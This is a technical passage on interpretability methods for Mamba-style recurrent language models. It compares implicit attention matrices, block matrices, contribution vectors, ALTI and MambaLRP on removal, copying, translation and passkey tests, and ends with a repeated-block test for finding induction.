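The convolution made the most difference and the sigmoid factor almost none. The gate helped only when the convolution was also present; without the convolution, adding the gate gave a worse result than the recurrence alone. The test measures agreement with human outlines in pictures, so it is indirect evidence about what a language model computes. When Zimerman and colleagues plotted matrices with and without these parts, they also saw the convolution smear the pattern, and more entries were clearly different from zero than in α.

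*Differential Mamba* (2025) cites the block matrix as a reason for applying a new design to the whole Mamba block instead of to the recurrence alone.

### Griffin, RWKV and Mamba-3

The same steps work for other recurrent models that combine a short filter, a linear recurrence and a gate. Griffin is a language model that mixes such a recurrence with attention over nearby tokens. Its recurrence keeps one number per channel. At each token it multiplies that number by a decay aₜ and adds the input, scaled by an input gate gₜ and by √(1 − aₜ²). Unrolling gives

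α(i,j) = (aᵢ aᵢ₋₁ ⋯ aⱼ₊₁) · √(1 − aⱼ²) · gⱼ

Griffin has no activation between the convolution and the recurrence, so H = W α M, without Z. Its gate uses GeLU, which is similar to SiLU.

RWKV, a recurrent model inspired by attention-free transformers, computes a weighted average of past values in each channel. In the version that Zimerman and colleagues treat, the weights are

α(i,j) = exp(kⱼ − (i−1−j)w) / Sᵢ for j < i

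α(i,i) = exp(u + kᵢ) / Sᵢ

where kⱼ is the key, w a learned decay rate, u a learned bonus for the current token, and Sᵢ the sum of all the exponentials in the row. The rows are positive and sum to 1, as in softmax attention. (The paper's own matrix formula attaches some keys to the wrong positions; the version here follows from its recurrence.) A sigmoid gate then scales each row. RWKV also mixes each token with the previous one before computing keys, gates and values, and Zimerman and colleagues ignore this mixing for the values. Their RWKV matrix therefore has the same problem with its columns as α has in Mamba. Multiplying it by a two-token version of M would repair this exactly, because no activation intervenes.

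Neither of these matrices has a query that can favour some earlier tokens over others. In row i, the ratio between the weights of two earlier tokens depends only on those tokens and on what came between them, so reading a second A can't raise the weight of B relative to that of another earlier token within a channel. Mamba can do this because its vector C weights the N coordinates of the state differently at each token. Griffin and this version of RWKV must look up tokens by their content either through their gates, which can turn channels on and off, or by combining several layers. A search for induction stripes in their individual matrices could miss this kind of lookup.

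Mamba-3 has no separate short convolution and no activation after it, so M and Z disappear from the block matrix. Adding the convolution back to a 440-million-parameter model slightly worsened perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.72 to 15.85. In models without attention, Lahoti and colleagues also removed the normalisation after the gate. This leaves H = W α, with the altered recurrence inside α. In hybrids with attention, they found that putting a normalisation back before the gate helped the model retrieve facts from texts longer than those in training.

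Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 mix the values of neighbouring tokens and then multiply the mixture by one key. Mamba-3 first multiplies each token's value by that token's own key and then mixes the products inside its recurrence, so column j refers to token j alone. A single Mamba-3 layer therefore can't attach the previous token's key to the current token's value, which is what the recall circuit of Koren and colleagues does. An earlier layer would have to carry the previous token forward, as in a transformer.

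### What the block matrix holds fixed

Like α, H is exact only for the text that produced it. Z and W also depend on that text, so H is a poor predictor of the output for any other text.

SiLU gives a simple example of the problem. At u = −2 the sigmoid is 0.119, so Z contains 0.119, and H suggests that the output should rise when u rises slightly. But the slope of SiLU at −2 is −0.091, so the output falls. The sigmoid is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point (u, SiLU(u)), so it correctly predicts the effect of setting u to zero but not the effect of changing u slightly.

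The keys are a larger omission. In the example, the first A has a weight of 0.162 in H, a fifth of the total. If the text began with D instead of A, the key at position 2 would encode D, the query at position 4 would not match it, and the whole weight of 0.81 would vanish. H does not reflect this dependence because it includes only the values that tokens supply, not their part in forming keys, queries, decays and gates.

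To measure the effect of a change, one has to make it. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, run a model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with chosen tokens replaced by an end-of-sequence marker. They take the difference in the response's log-probability and divide it among the replaced tokens, working backwards through the model. At each operation they use the slope between the two observed values in place of the derivative. If both the weight and the value in a product have changed, they split the joint effect equally:

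ΔY = P̄ ΔV + ΔP V̄

P stands for the weights, V for the values, and the bars for averages over the two runs. In Gated DeltaNet layers, the method follows simultaneous changes in values, keys, queries and gates, which H holds fixed. The resulting contributions are signed and add up to the measured difference.

On a 9-billion-parameter hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet, Liang and colleagues' DeltaTrace beat an earlier method, FlashTrace, on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by another. Both measures track how fast the response's probability falls as one deletes the highest-ranked tokens. DeltaTrace gives one number per prompt token for the whole response, and these numbers depend on the replacement token and on the equal split, which is a convention. Because it doesn't produce a token-to-token matrix for each layer, it complements the block matrix but doesn't help to find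 the layer where a pattern arises.

### Contribution vectors

H still has a separate matrix for each channel, and it leaves out the output projection, which comes later. Pitorro and Treviso (*LATIM*, 2025) instead compute a vector Tᵢ(xⱼ) for each pair of tokens, which is the part of the block's output at position i that came from token j. Each vector has the width of the residual stream, and the vectors for all j up to i should add up to the block's output at i. In the recall circuit above, this removes the channels that the output projection discards, which no average over channels can do.

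The calculation follows token j through the block:

1. Project token j and multiply it by each of the filter's weights. This gives one piece for each of the positions j to j+3 that the token reaches.
2. Apply SiLU to each piece separately.
3. Multiply each piece by the matching entry of α in every channel, add the direct term where the piece has reached position i itself, and sum the pieces.
4. Multiply by the gate at position i. In Mamba-2, multiply also by the normalisation's scale, which one first computes from the complete vector and then treats as a constant.
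5. Apply the output projection.

The second step is an approximation, because dividing the recurrence's input exactly among tokens requires a function for which f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), which SiLU doesn't satisfy. SiLU(1) is 0.73, so two pieces of 1 give 1.46, while SiLU(2) is 1.76. The error is much larger for large pieces of opposite sign. For example, SiLU(3) + SiLU(−3) is 2.72, but SiLU(0) is 0.

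The only continuous functions with the required property are straight lines through the origin, and none of them resembles SiLU over a wide range. Pitorro and Treviso tried several Taylor approximations around zero, but were surprised to find that applying SiLU itself to each piece gave the smallest error in every layer of both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2.

The approximation isn't forced on us, because the block matrix handles the same activation without error. It computes the sigmoid from the complete sum and then treats it as a constant, which is how Pitorro and Treviso handle the normalisation. Using the entries of H for all channels, one can write

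Tᵢ(xⱼ) = W_out (H(i,j) ∘ xⱼ)

where ∘ multiplies channel by channel, xⱼ is the projected token, and W_out is the output projection. With the direct term included, these vectors add up to the block's output apart from the bias term.

The running example shows how much the two methods differ. Let x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 in one channel, with the 0.8 and 0.2 filter and a gate of 1. The convolution gives 1.8 at position 2, SiLU turns this into 1.545, and the output at position 4 is 0.81 × 1.545 = 1.25.

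| Method | From B | From the first A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid held fixed (as in H) | 1.11 | 0.14 | 1.25 |
| SiLU on each piece (as in LaTIM) | 1.08 | 0.09 | 1.17 |

LaTIM leaves out about 7 per cent of the output here but ranks the tokens in the same order. Contributions with the correct sum account for the whole output, but that doesn't prove it has been divided correctly among the tokens, since holding the sigmoid fixed is also a choice.

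### How large the error is, and a model without it

Pitorro and Treviso measured the approximation error in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 with 48 layers, as the average difference between a layer's real output and the sum of its contribution vectors. They also made this sum exact by gradually removing the SiLU activation while continuing the model's pretraining on roughly a billion tokens of web text. For comparison, they trained one version with ReLU and one that kept SiLU.

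They then fine-tuned the models to translate German into English. The alignment error rate compares the contribution scores with reference links between source and translated words, and lower is better. COMET is an automatic measure of translation quality, and higher is better.

| Activation | Alignment error rate | COMET | Approximation error, layers 0–16 | Layers 16–32 | Layers 32–48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
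| SiLU, original model | 0.47 | 83.4 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| SiLU, further pretraining | 0.46 | 83.6 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.46 | 83.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU | 0.51 | 82.8 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.07 |

In the original model, the approximation error more than doubles from the early layers to the late ones. The errors are absolute, so part of the growth may come from larger outputs in later layers. How serious an error of 0.57 is depends on the size of the layer's outputs, so anyone using LaTIM on a particular layer would need to compute the relative error there, which these figures don't give.

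Removing the SiLU activation eliminated the approximation error and reduced translation quality only slightly. But the alignment error rate fell only from 0.47 to 0.46, and further pretraining with SiLU left in place achieved the same result, so the approximation doesn't seem to limit the scores on this task. Even with SiLU, LaTIM identified the right source tokens in copying and translation better than α alone.

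The model can do without the activation, which is consistent with other evidence. When *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) added parts of Mamba-2 one at a time to plain linear attention, a two-token convolution improved accuracy considerably, and adding SiLU after it helped only a little. But the retrained Mamba's contribution vectors are exact only for its own computation, and the original model may divide the work among its layers differently. The vectors also have zero error only in their sum, and they predict the effect of replacing a token no better than H does.

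### Which form to use

The right form depends on what one wants to know about a layer.

| Purpose | Form | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| See where a query matches a key, and how much the decay leaves of it | α | The value may come from up to three tokens earlier |
| See which tokens' values reach one channel or head | H | Add the direct term, and account for the bias |
| Measure what a token adds to the residual stream | Tᵢ(xⱼ), computed from H | It gives no credit for a token's part in forming keys |
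| Compare with published LaTIM scores | Tᵢ(xⱼ), with SiLU on each piece | Check the relative error in the layer |
| Find out what happens if a token changes | A second run of the model | The result depends on the replacement |

Both α and the contribution vectors are useful when looking for induction. In the example, a strong α(4,2) means that the query for A has matched the key stored at B's position. A strong contribution from B means that the layer has also passed on B's value. A layer with a strong α(4,2) but a weak contribution from B may be matching the prefix and then returning the wrong token. If B's contribution is strong but α(4,2) is weak, the convolution may have carried B's value into C's position, where the layer reads it without any match to the earlier A.

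Contribution vectors also take less storage than the full set of matrices. For a thousand tokens, one layer of the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba has about 500,000 pairs of positions, each with a vector of 2,560 numbers. At 32 bits per number, the vectors take 5 gigabytes, a quarter of what α takes for all channels in dense form. A single output position needs only a thousand vectors, or about 10 megabytes.

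## Reducing the matrices to one score per token pair, and checking the scores

A Mamba-1 model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers, each of which widens the residual stream's 1,024 coordinates to 2,048 channels. Every channel has its own implicit attention matrix, so each pair of tokens has 98,304 weights. A Mamba-2 of the same size, with 64 channels to a head, has 1,536 weights per pair. Both have too many matrices to search by eye, so researchers combine the weights into one score per pair, and the result depends heavily on how they combine them. In Pitorro and Treviso's tests on a small Mamba-2 that had learned to copy, two scores for the same layer reached average precisions of 0.49 and 0.86.

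### Averaging and multiplying the matrices

The simplest score is the mean over a layer's D channels:

ᾱ(i,j) = (1/D) Σ_d α_d(i,j)

Because the entries of α can be positive or negative, averaging them across channels can hide a dependence between tokens. Suppose a layer has two channels, with α(4,2) = 0.8 in one and −0.8 in the other, so the mean is zero. If token 2 has the value 1 in the first channel and −1 in the second, it contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 to the first channel's output and −0.8 × −1 = 0.8 to the second's. With gates of 1 and an output projection that adds the channels, token 2 contributes 1.6 to the residual stream.

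Averaging absolute values gives 0.8 instead of zero, but it can also give a nonzero score to a token that contributes nothing to the output. If token 2 has the value 1 in both channels, the outputs are 0.8 and −0.8, which the projection adds to zero, but the mean of the absolute values is still 0.8. Distinguishing the two cases requires the token's values and the output projection, which neither mean uses.

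Rollout extends the mean across layers. Ali and colleagues took it over from transformer research in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*. For a model with Λ layers,

R = (I + ᾱ_Λ) ⋯ (I + ᾱ₂)(I + ᾱ₁)

The identity matrix I stands for the residual stream, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged. If layer 1 moves information from position 1 to position 2 with weight 0.5, and layer 2 moves it from position 2 to position 4 with weight 0.6, the product's (4,1) entry is 0.3, although neither layer connects positions 1 and 4 directly.

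Rollout assumes that layer 2 reads whatever layer 1 wrote, but layer 2 may read different coordinates of the residual stream. The relative size of I and ᾱ is also a problem. In a transformer, each row of attention weights sums to 1, which fixes the scale. In Mamba-1, doubling C and the direct term while halving the output projection would leave the model's function unchanged, but α would double and the rollout would change.

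Ali and colleagues also define a score for a particular prediction, such as one class of image. They take the gradient g of that prediction's score with respect to each block's output and use it to weight the matrix:

β = I + (mean_d(g_d) ∘ ᾱ)₊

The subscript + means that negative entries become zero. They then multiply the β matrices of all layers, as in rollout. The transformer method they adapted clamps the product of gradient and relevance in each head, then averages. The Mamba version averages first, so channels of opposite sign can cancel before the clamp. The gradient also has one value per position and channel, not one per pair of tokens, so it can't distinguish between pairs.

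### Scores from contribution vectors

The contribution vector Tᵢ(xⱼ) already combines the channels through the gate and the output projection, so it gets both two-channel cases right. Pitorro and Treviso turn it into a number in three ways, all borrowed from work on transformers. The first is its length:

C(i,j) = ‖Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₂

The norm measures how much token j adds at position i, but it ignores whether other tokens cancel the addition. ALTI takes this into account by asking how close each contribution comes to the block's whole output yᵢ:

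C(i,j) ∝ [‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁]₊

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The scores in each row are then scaled to sum to 1. Take three tokens that contribute (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1), so that the output is (1, 1). Their norms are 3, 2 and 1. ALTI gives the first two tokens nothing and the third everything, because subtracting either of the first two from the output makes it larger. The norm is therefore better for finding everything a layer moves, while ALTI is better for finding what survives in the sum.

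Neither score shows whether a contribution helps to predict a particular token w. ALTI-Logit takes the dot product of each contribution with w's output embedding u_w, which gives its direct effect on the token's score, and then traces the contribution back to the input through the layers below:

C(i,k) = Σ_ℓ Σⱼ (Tᵢ(xⱼ) · u_w) R_ℓ₋₁(j,k)

In layer ℓ, xⱼ is the vector at position j, and R_ℓ₋₁(j,k) is the share of xⱼ that comes from input token k. Multiplying the lower layers' share matrices gives R_ℓ₋₁, much as in rollout. The result is signed. It also covers the whole model, which is a disadvantage when a search has to locate a mechanism in a particular layer.

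### MambaLRP: working backwards from the output

The main alternative never builds a token-to-token matrix. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with an output score and divides it among the inputs, going backwards layer by layer. Its guiding rule, conservation, is that the relevance should add up to the same total at every layer.

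In the basic version, a number's relevance is its value multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues show that this rule breaks conservation at three points in a Mamba block, and they fix each one by treating part of the computation as constant.

- **SiLU.** For negative inputs, slope times input can have the wrong sign. MambaLRP holds the sigmoid fixed.
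- **The recurrence.** Δ, B and C depend on the input, so gradients also flow through them and add relevance that the output doesn't contain. MambaLRP holds the decay, the write parameters and C fixed.
- **The gate.** The gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If both equal x, the output is x², but gradient times input gives 2x². MambaLRP treats half of the product as constant, which halves the relevance that each branch receives.

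MambaLRP's first two repairs hold the same quantities fixed as the block matrix, so MambaLRP also omits the first A's contribution to the key at B. Unlike the block matrix, it gives some of the credit to the gate's input and follows the signal through the whole model.

For each output, the method takes one forward and one backward pass and gives one signed score per input token. A map with a row for every output position requires repeating the backward pass for each row. Conservation holds only approximately in practice, because the model's bias terms absorb some of the relevance, which is then not assigned to any token.

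### What happens when one removes the tokens

If a score reflects what a model uses, removing the highest-scoring inputs should quickly damage its output, and removing the lowest-scoring ones should hardly matter. Ali and colleagues tested this on images with Vision Mamba, which reads an image as a sequence of patches in both directions. They masked between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels in order of score and recorded how often the model's top prediction was still correct. The area under the curve of accuracy against the share of pixels masked should be low when they mask the highest-scoring pixels first and high when they mask the lowest-scoring first.

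Zimerman and colleagues repeated the test with the block matrix instead of α. The results for both matrices, and for the corresponding scores of a vision transformer, are areas expressed as percentages.

| Score | Most relevant first: α | Block matrix | Transformer | Least relevant first: α | Block matrix | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
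| Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| Gradient-weighted | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |

The block matrix beats α in all six comparisons, usually by a wide margin. The comparison with the transformer is much less informative, since the models may react differently to masking. Ali and colleagues noticed that with α, Vision Mamba mostly had lower areas in both directions, and suggested that it might be more sensitive to blacked-out patches.

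For text, Ali and colleagues used two variants. In the activation test, they replaced every word with a marker for unknown words, restored the most relevant words first, and measured the probability of the correct answer. In the pruning test, they replaced the least relevant words first and measured the squared change in the model's output scores. On IMDb film reviews, a 130-million-parameter Mamba fine-tuned to classify them as positive or negative gave results similar to BERT's, or occasionally better, though the two models' output scales differ too much for a direct comparison.

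They also tested larger models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, without fine-tuning. The 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba scored 0.915 for activation, where higher is better, and 1.765 for pruning, where lower is better. A Pythia transformer of similar size, with an established transformer method, scored 0.909 and 1.832. The comparison of different scores for the same Mamba is more informative:

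| Score for the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba | Activation | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted, block matrix | 0.934 | 1.588 |
| Gradient-weighted, α | 0.915 | 1.765 |
| Rollout, mean over channels | 0.881 | 2.102 |
| Rollout, maximum over channels | 0.842 | 1.899 |
| Rollout, minimum over channels | 0.761 | 2.344 |
| Gradient-weighted α without the clamp | 0.756 | 2.421 |

Dropping the clamp turned the best α-based score into the worst. This may be partly because these scores multiply matrices across layers, so two negative entries on the same route give a positive product, and evidence against a prediction is counted as evidence for it. Clamping prevents this, but it also discards every negative dependence, including any channel that suppresses a token. That is acceptable for ranking words by relevance but a poor default when looking for a mechanism, because a consistently negative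 stripe would be just as interesting as a positive one.

The block matrix improves activation by about 2 per cent and pruning by 10 per cent in this model. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, activation rises from 0.918 to 0.939 and pruning falls from 1.239 to 1.082. The caption in Zimerman and colleagues' paper reverses the directions, but these changes are improvements according to both the paper's discussion and the earlier results. Zimerman and colleagues found similar gains on IMDb, where including the gate consistently helped.

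Both groups also used their scores to improve prompts. The AMPLIFY method takes the words that a small model's explanation marks as important and adds them to the examples in a prompt. On Snarks, a test of recognising sarcasm, the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba's accuracy rose from 44.5 per cent to 53.1 with α and 56.2 with the block matrix. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the two matrices gave nearly the same accuracy on two of three tasks. A better prompt shows that the marked words are useful, but not that the explained model relied on them.

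Rezaei Jafari and colleagues combined both orders of removal into one number by taking the area under the output-score curve when the least relevant inputs are removed first and subtracting the area when the most relevant are removed first. A random ranking scores about zero, and higher is better. On film-review sentences with a 130-million-parameter Mamba, rollout got 0.66, the gradient-weighted score got 1.19 and MambaLRP got 1.98. With Vision Mamba on ImageNet, they got 2.43, 2.68 and 4.72. MambaLRP beat the other two on every dataset and at every model size they tested. It also beat three general gradient-based methods and a simpler version of relevance propagation, but the comparison didn't include any score built on the block matrix.

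They also removed their three repairs one at a time. Without the repair to the recurrence, the score fell from 1.98 to 0.58 on film reviews and from 4.72 to 0.14 on ImageNet. Without the SiLU repair, the scores fell only to 1.94 and 4.62. This agrees with the earlier finding that the sigmoid factor contributes almost nothing to the block matrix's accuracy.

Removal tests are useful because they measure what the model does. But a text full of unknown-word markers is unlike anything in training, so part of the damage may come from the strangeness of the input. Removing a token from Mamba also changes later keys and decays, which all of these scores hold fixed. A score could therefore describe the original computation correctly and still rank tokens badly by this measure. The tests also check only the ranking of input tokens for the final output, while a search for induction has to establish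 whether a particular layer at position 40 really reads from position 6.

### A copying test with an expected answer

Pitorro and Treviso designed a test for maps of single layers. They trained 13-million-parameter Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models, each with eight layers, to read a string of 50 tokens followed by a separator and then repeat the string. The vocabulary had 32 tokens, and the state size N was 16 for Mamba-1 and 128 for Mamba-2. They gave layer 4 an initialisation that imitates attention-like patterns and helps models learn recall, because SSMs learn this task slowly from ordinary starting weights.

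When a model copies, each position in the copy should draw on the corresponding position in the source, making a diagonal stripe in the map. Copying showed up at layer 4 in Mamba-1 and layer 3 in Mamba-2, so Pitorro and Treviso took their maps from those layers. They compared these maps with a reference matrix that has ones on three neighbouring diagonals and zeros elsewhere.

They report three measures. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen entry on the diagonals scores higher than a randomly chosen one off them, so 0.5 is chance. Average precision is high when a map's highest scores are all on the diagonals. With three correct positions out of 50, a random ranking would get roughly 0.1. Recall at K is the share of the correct entries that are among the K highest-scoring entries.

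| Score | Mamba-1: AUC | Average precision | Recall at K | Mamba-2: AUC | Average precision | Recall at K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Gradient-weighted α | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| Contribution norm | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| ALTI | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
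| ALTI-Logit | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In Mamba-2, the contribution norm recovers the expected pattern almost completely, while α recovers it only partly. In Mamba-1, the norm's advantage is much smaller: it raises average precision from 0.36 to 0.41, and ALTI reaches 0.47. The smaller state may be the reason. A single Mamba-1 channel with N = 16 can't produce an exact stripe over 50 different positions, so the layer itself may spread its weight, in which case even a perfect map would look blurred. The experiment doesn't show whether this or a failure of the scores explains the weaker results.

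It also doesn't show which part of the calculation produces the gain. The contribution vectors add the convolution, the gate and the output projection all at once, and the comparison leaves out the block matrix, which includes the convolution and the gate.

### Translation and passkeys

Translation provides another check on the scores. The alignment error rate compares them with links that people drew between source and translated words. Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned pretrained Mamba models on German–English and French–English translation. The models' maps had these error rates for German–English (lower is better).

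| Score | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-1, 370M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 370M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α, best layer | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gradient-weighted α, best layer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Contribution norm, best layer | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| ALTI, best layer | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| MambaLRP, whole model | 0.50 | 0.47 | – | – |
| ALTI-Logit, whole model | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

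The contribution norm is clearly better than α, probably because α leaves out the convolution. The copying reference tolerates a shift of one position in either direction, but a word alignment that is off by one word is wrong.

The gap between the norm and MambaLRP is less impressive. The norm leads by only 0.03 in the larger Mamba-1, even with the advantage of being taken from the best of 48 layers while MambaLRP covers the whole model. The norm's lead is bigger on the IWSLT17 translation data, at 0.49 against 0.68 for German–English, but the reference links there come from another program, AwesomeAlign, rather than people.

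In the passkey task, the model reads a long text that contains one or more named numbers and must then give the number for one name. With a single passkey in 1,024 tokens, all four Mamba-2 models that Pitorro and Treviso tested, from 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters, answered correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. With more passkeys, accuracy depended strongly on whether the requested one came first.

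| Position of the right passkey | 130M | 370M | 780M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of two | 74.3% | 65.4% | 76.9% | 81.7% |
| Second of two | 41.2% | 47.3% | 59.1% | 43.6% |
| First of four | 46.9% | 53.6% | 82.0% | 64.4% |
| Later among four | 22.2% | 26.7% | 53.4% | 31.8% |

In the 370-million-parameter model, accuracy is 38 and 101 per cent higher when the right passkey comes first. The paper describes these figures as declines in accuracy, but the declines are 28 and 50 per cent. The preference for the first passkey is large either way, and it appears at every model size.

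One of the paper's maps shows the 370-million-parameter model making this mistake. The text gave 4612365 as the number for "determined-consignment" and later 5661907 for "itchy-obligation". When asked for the second number, the model returned the first. The contribution norm highlighted the two numbers, while α also highlighted "determined", "number for" and "mentioned". Pitorro and Treviso call these extra tokens misleading. But "determined" may not be misleading, because it is part of the name of the passkey the model returned, and a model that had matched the wrong name could well have used it.

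Still, unlike the copying test, this example shows the map putting weight on the wrong number the model gave as well as on the correct one. A map that only reproduced what the task required wouldn't have done this. But a single example doesn't show how often the weight follows the model's errors.

They used the norm in the same way to examine a task in which Mamba-2 had to find the three most frequent made-up words in a text. One word occurred 68 times, and its first few occurrences had much higher scores than the rest. If the scores are right, this would explain why Mamba counts words badly.

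### Conflicting rankings

MambaLRP's results vary widely between tests. On copying, it had an AUC of 0.40, worse than chance. On translation, it beat ALTI-Logit, the other whole-model score, in all six comparisons. In the MambaLRP paper's own removal tests, it beat every competing method. The paper also tested an instruction-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba on text with a passkey hidden among repeated filler sentences, at eleven depths and three text lengths. The tokens that MambaLRP ranked highest were at the passkey.

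The ranking can reverse even on the same kind of data. For Vision Mamba on ImageNet, MambaLRP did far better than gradient-weighted α in Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' removal test. But when Ali and colleagues measured how well each method's maps overlap with the object's outline, gradient-weighted α scored 54.2 per cent and the LRP-based method 50.0. In the same test, using the block matrix raised the gradient-weighted score to 62.5 per cent, above the vision transformer's 60.6. Removing the clamp from the α version lowered its score to 48.7.

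These results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. A map gets a high overlap score by covering the whole object. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues show an elephant whose tusks stand out in the MambaLRP map, and another picture where a watermark in Chinese influenced the model's prediction. If a classifier relies on a watermark, a map that highlights the watermark is right about the classifier but gets a lower overlap score.

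Similarly, the copying test suits scores for single layers. MambaLRP follows a signal through all eight layers to the output, and the total may not form the same stripe as one layer's reading pattern. That may explain a poor result, but an AUC below chance suggests that something else is wrong, perhaps with how signed relevances enter the ranking. Each of these methods also scores best in the main tests of the paper that introduced it.

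### The right answer for the task and the right answer for the model

More fundamentally, the copying test's reference matrix shows where the information should come from, given the task, but doesn't establish where the layer actually reads. A method that drew three diagonals without looking at the model would get a perfect score.

A model that copies flawlessly doesn't have to produce those diagonals in any one layer. An earlier layer may have moved each token's information a few positions along, so the correct place to read lies off the expected diagonal. Also, because the vocabulary is small, most positions in a string of 50 tokens hold a token that occurs elsewhere in the string. A layer that looks up only the current token will therefore find several matches, and other layers may then determine which match to follow. A faithful map of the lookup layer would show all of the matches, and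 the test would count the extra ones as errors.

The reference also isn't independent of the maps. Pitorro and Treviso justify the three diagonals by citing a pattern in the maps centred around the diagonal, and they note that both models had learned an off-diagonal pattern instead of a direct match between identical tokens. So they chose the expected answer partly by looking at the output of the methods they were testing. They also chose the layers by inspection. In Mamba-1, copying appeared in the layer they had initialised for it, which is reassuring about the location but makes the model less typical. In Mamba-2, it appeared one layer earlier.

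For induction, the width of the reference matters most. Three neighbouring diagonals cover the source token, the one before it and the one after it. A layer that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and a layer that finds the token *after* that occurrence would therefore both pass. An induction score has to distinguish them, because induction requires the token after the earlier occurrence.

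The contribution norm may still be a good score. An average precision of 0.86 would be unlikely if the map were unrelated to the computation, and the translation results on pretrained models support the same conclusion. But the test can't show which of two differing maps is more accurate, because the less tidy one might be the correct description of the layer.

Two of the papers draw opposite conclusions when a map puts its weight outside the expected place. Pitorro and Treviso's copying test treats this as evidence of a fault in the map. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat it as evidence of a fault in the model, and propose their passkey measure as a way to catch models that give the right answer while relying on irrelevant text. Either reading can be correct, and choosing between them takes evidence from outside the map, such as the effect of changing the text where the map puts its weight.

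Human attention is an even less direct reference for checking the scores. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) set negative relevance to zero in MambaLRP maps of a Vision Mamba, then compared the maps with eye-tracking data. Agreement was weak on natural images. For chest X-rays, the gaze data came from a single radiologist. On these images, a measure of overlap between the two distributions reached 0.82 out of 1, the best of any model and method in the study, but the correlation between the maps was −0.01.

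We would expect a correlation of zero and a high overlap if both maps were spread over most of the image. This explanation fits the results better than Stefani and colleagues' interpretation that the model attends to the right region but distributes its attention differently within it. If both maps were concentrated in one shared region and close to zero elsewhere, that alone would produce a positive correlation.

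They state that resembling human gaze doesn't make a method or model better, and their results support this. The Vision Mamba with the highest overlap classified only 64 per cent of the X-rays correctly, the lowest accuracy of any single model in the study. When they froze most of a vision transformer's weights during fine-tuning, its overlap with the radiologist's gaze rose from 0.48 to 0.65, while its accuracy fell from 81 to 74 per cent.

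## Searching for induction and copying with the scores

The three-diagonal reference of Pitorro and Treviso can't separate the earlier occurrence of the current token from the token after it, which is the one needed for induction. Transformer researchers tell the two apart by feeding a model the same sequence of random tokens twice and measuring the attention at one exact position. The same test works for Mamba, but the short convolution, signed weights and decay affect how to compute the score and what counts as a high score.

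### The repeated-block test

Draw T different tokens at random and feed the model this block twice in a row. The model can then predict the second copy only from the first. At position i in the second copy, the same token stood earlier at position i−T, and the token that followed it stood at i−T+1. The search goes as follows:

1. Put a start-of-text token or some other filler in front, then run the model on many such texts, using several block lengths.
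2. Compare the loss on the two copies, and go on only if it falls on the second.
3. For each position i in the second copy, take row i of the matrix under study, make all entries positive, and divide by their sum. Each entry is then a share of the row's weight.
4. Average three of these shares over the rows. The share at i−T+1 is the induction score, the share at i−T the same-token score, and the share at i−1 the previous-token score.
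5. Keep the second block, replace the first with other random tokens, and measure the same positions again as a baseline.

The matrix can be α, the block matrix H, or the norms of a layer's contribution vectors. The norms are the easiest to start with, because they give only one map per layer. A promising layer can then be searched channel by channel.

For transformers, *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) writes the score out as a formula. With a block of N tokens and attention weights a,

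PM = 1/(N−1) · Σₜ a(t, t−N+1), for t from N+1 to 2N−1

The sum stops one token before the end of the second copy because the text contains no next token to predict there. Block lengths vary widely between papers. The speech paper averages over 40 texts with N = 50, *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses 16 blocks of 128 tokens, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) uses 100 blocks of 8 to 20 tokens.

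For Mamba, varying the block length T within one search helps distinguish channels that match content from those that read at a fixed distance. A channel that always reads from 49 steps back gets a perfect induction score at T = 50, even though it doesn't match content. At T = 40 its score collapses, while the stripe of a channel that matches content moves with T. Short blocks also make the test fairer for Mamba-1, because its small state limits how long an exact stripe can be.

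Even without induction, a model can predict the repeated block much better than a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens, which has a loss of 10.8 nats. If it spreads its probability evenly over the block's 50 tokens, the loss falls to ln 50 = 3.9 nats. If it also drops each token once it has reappeared, the average loss is about 3.0 nats. A shuffled second copy contains the same tokens in a different order, so the difference in loss between the shuffled and the faithful copy is the part that induction could explain.

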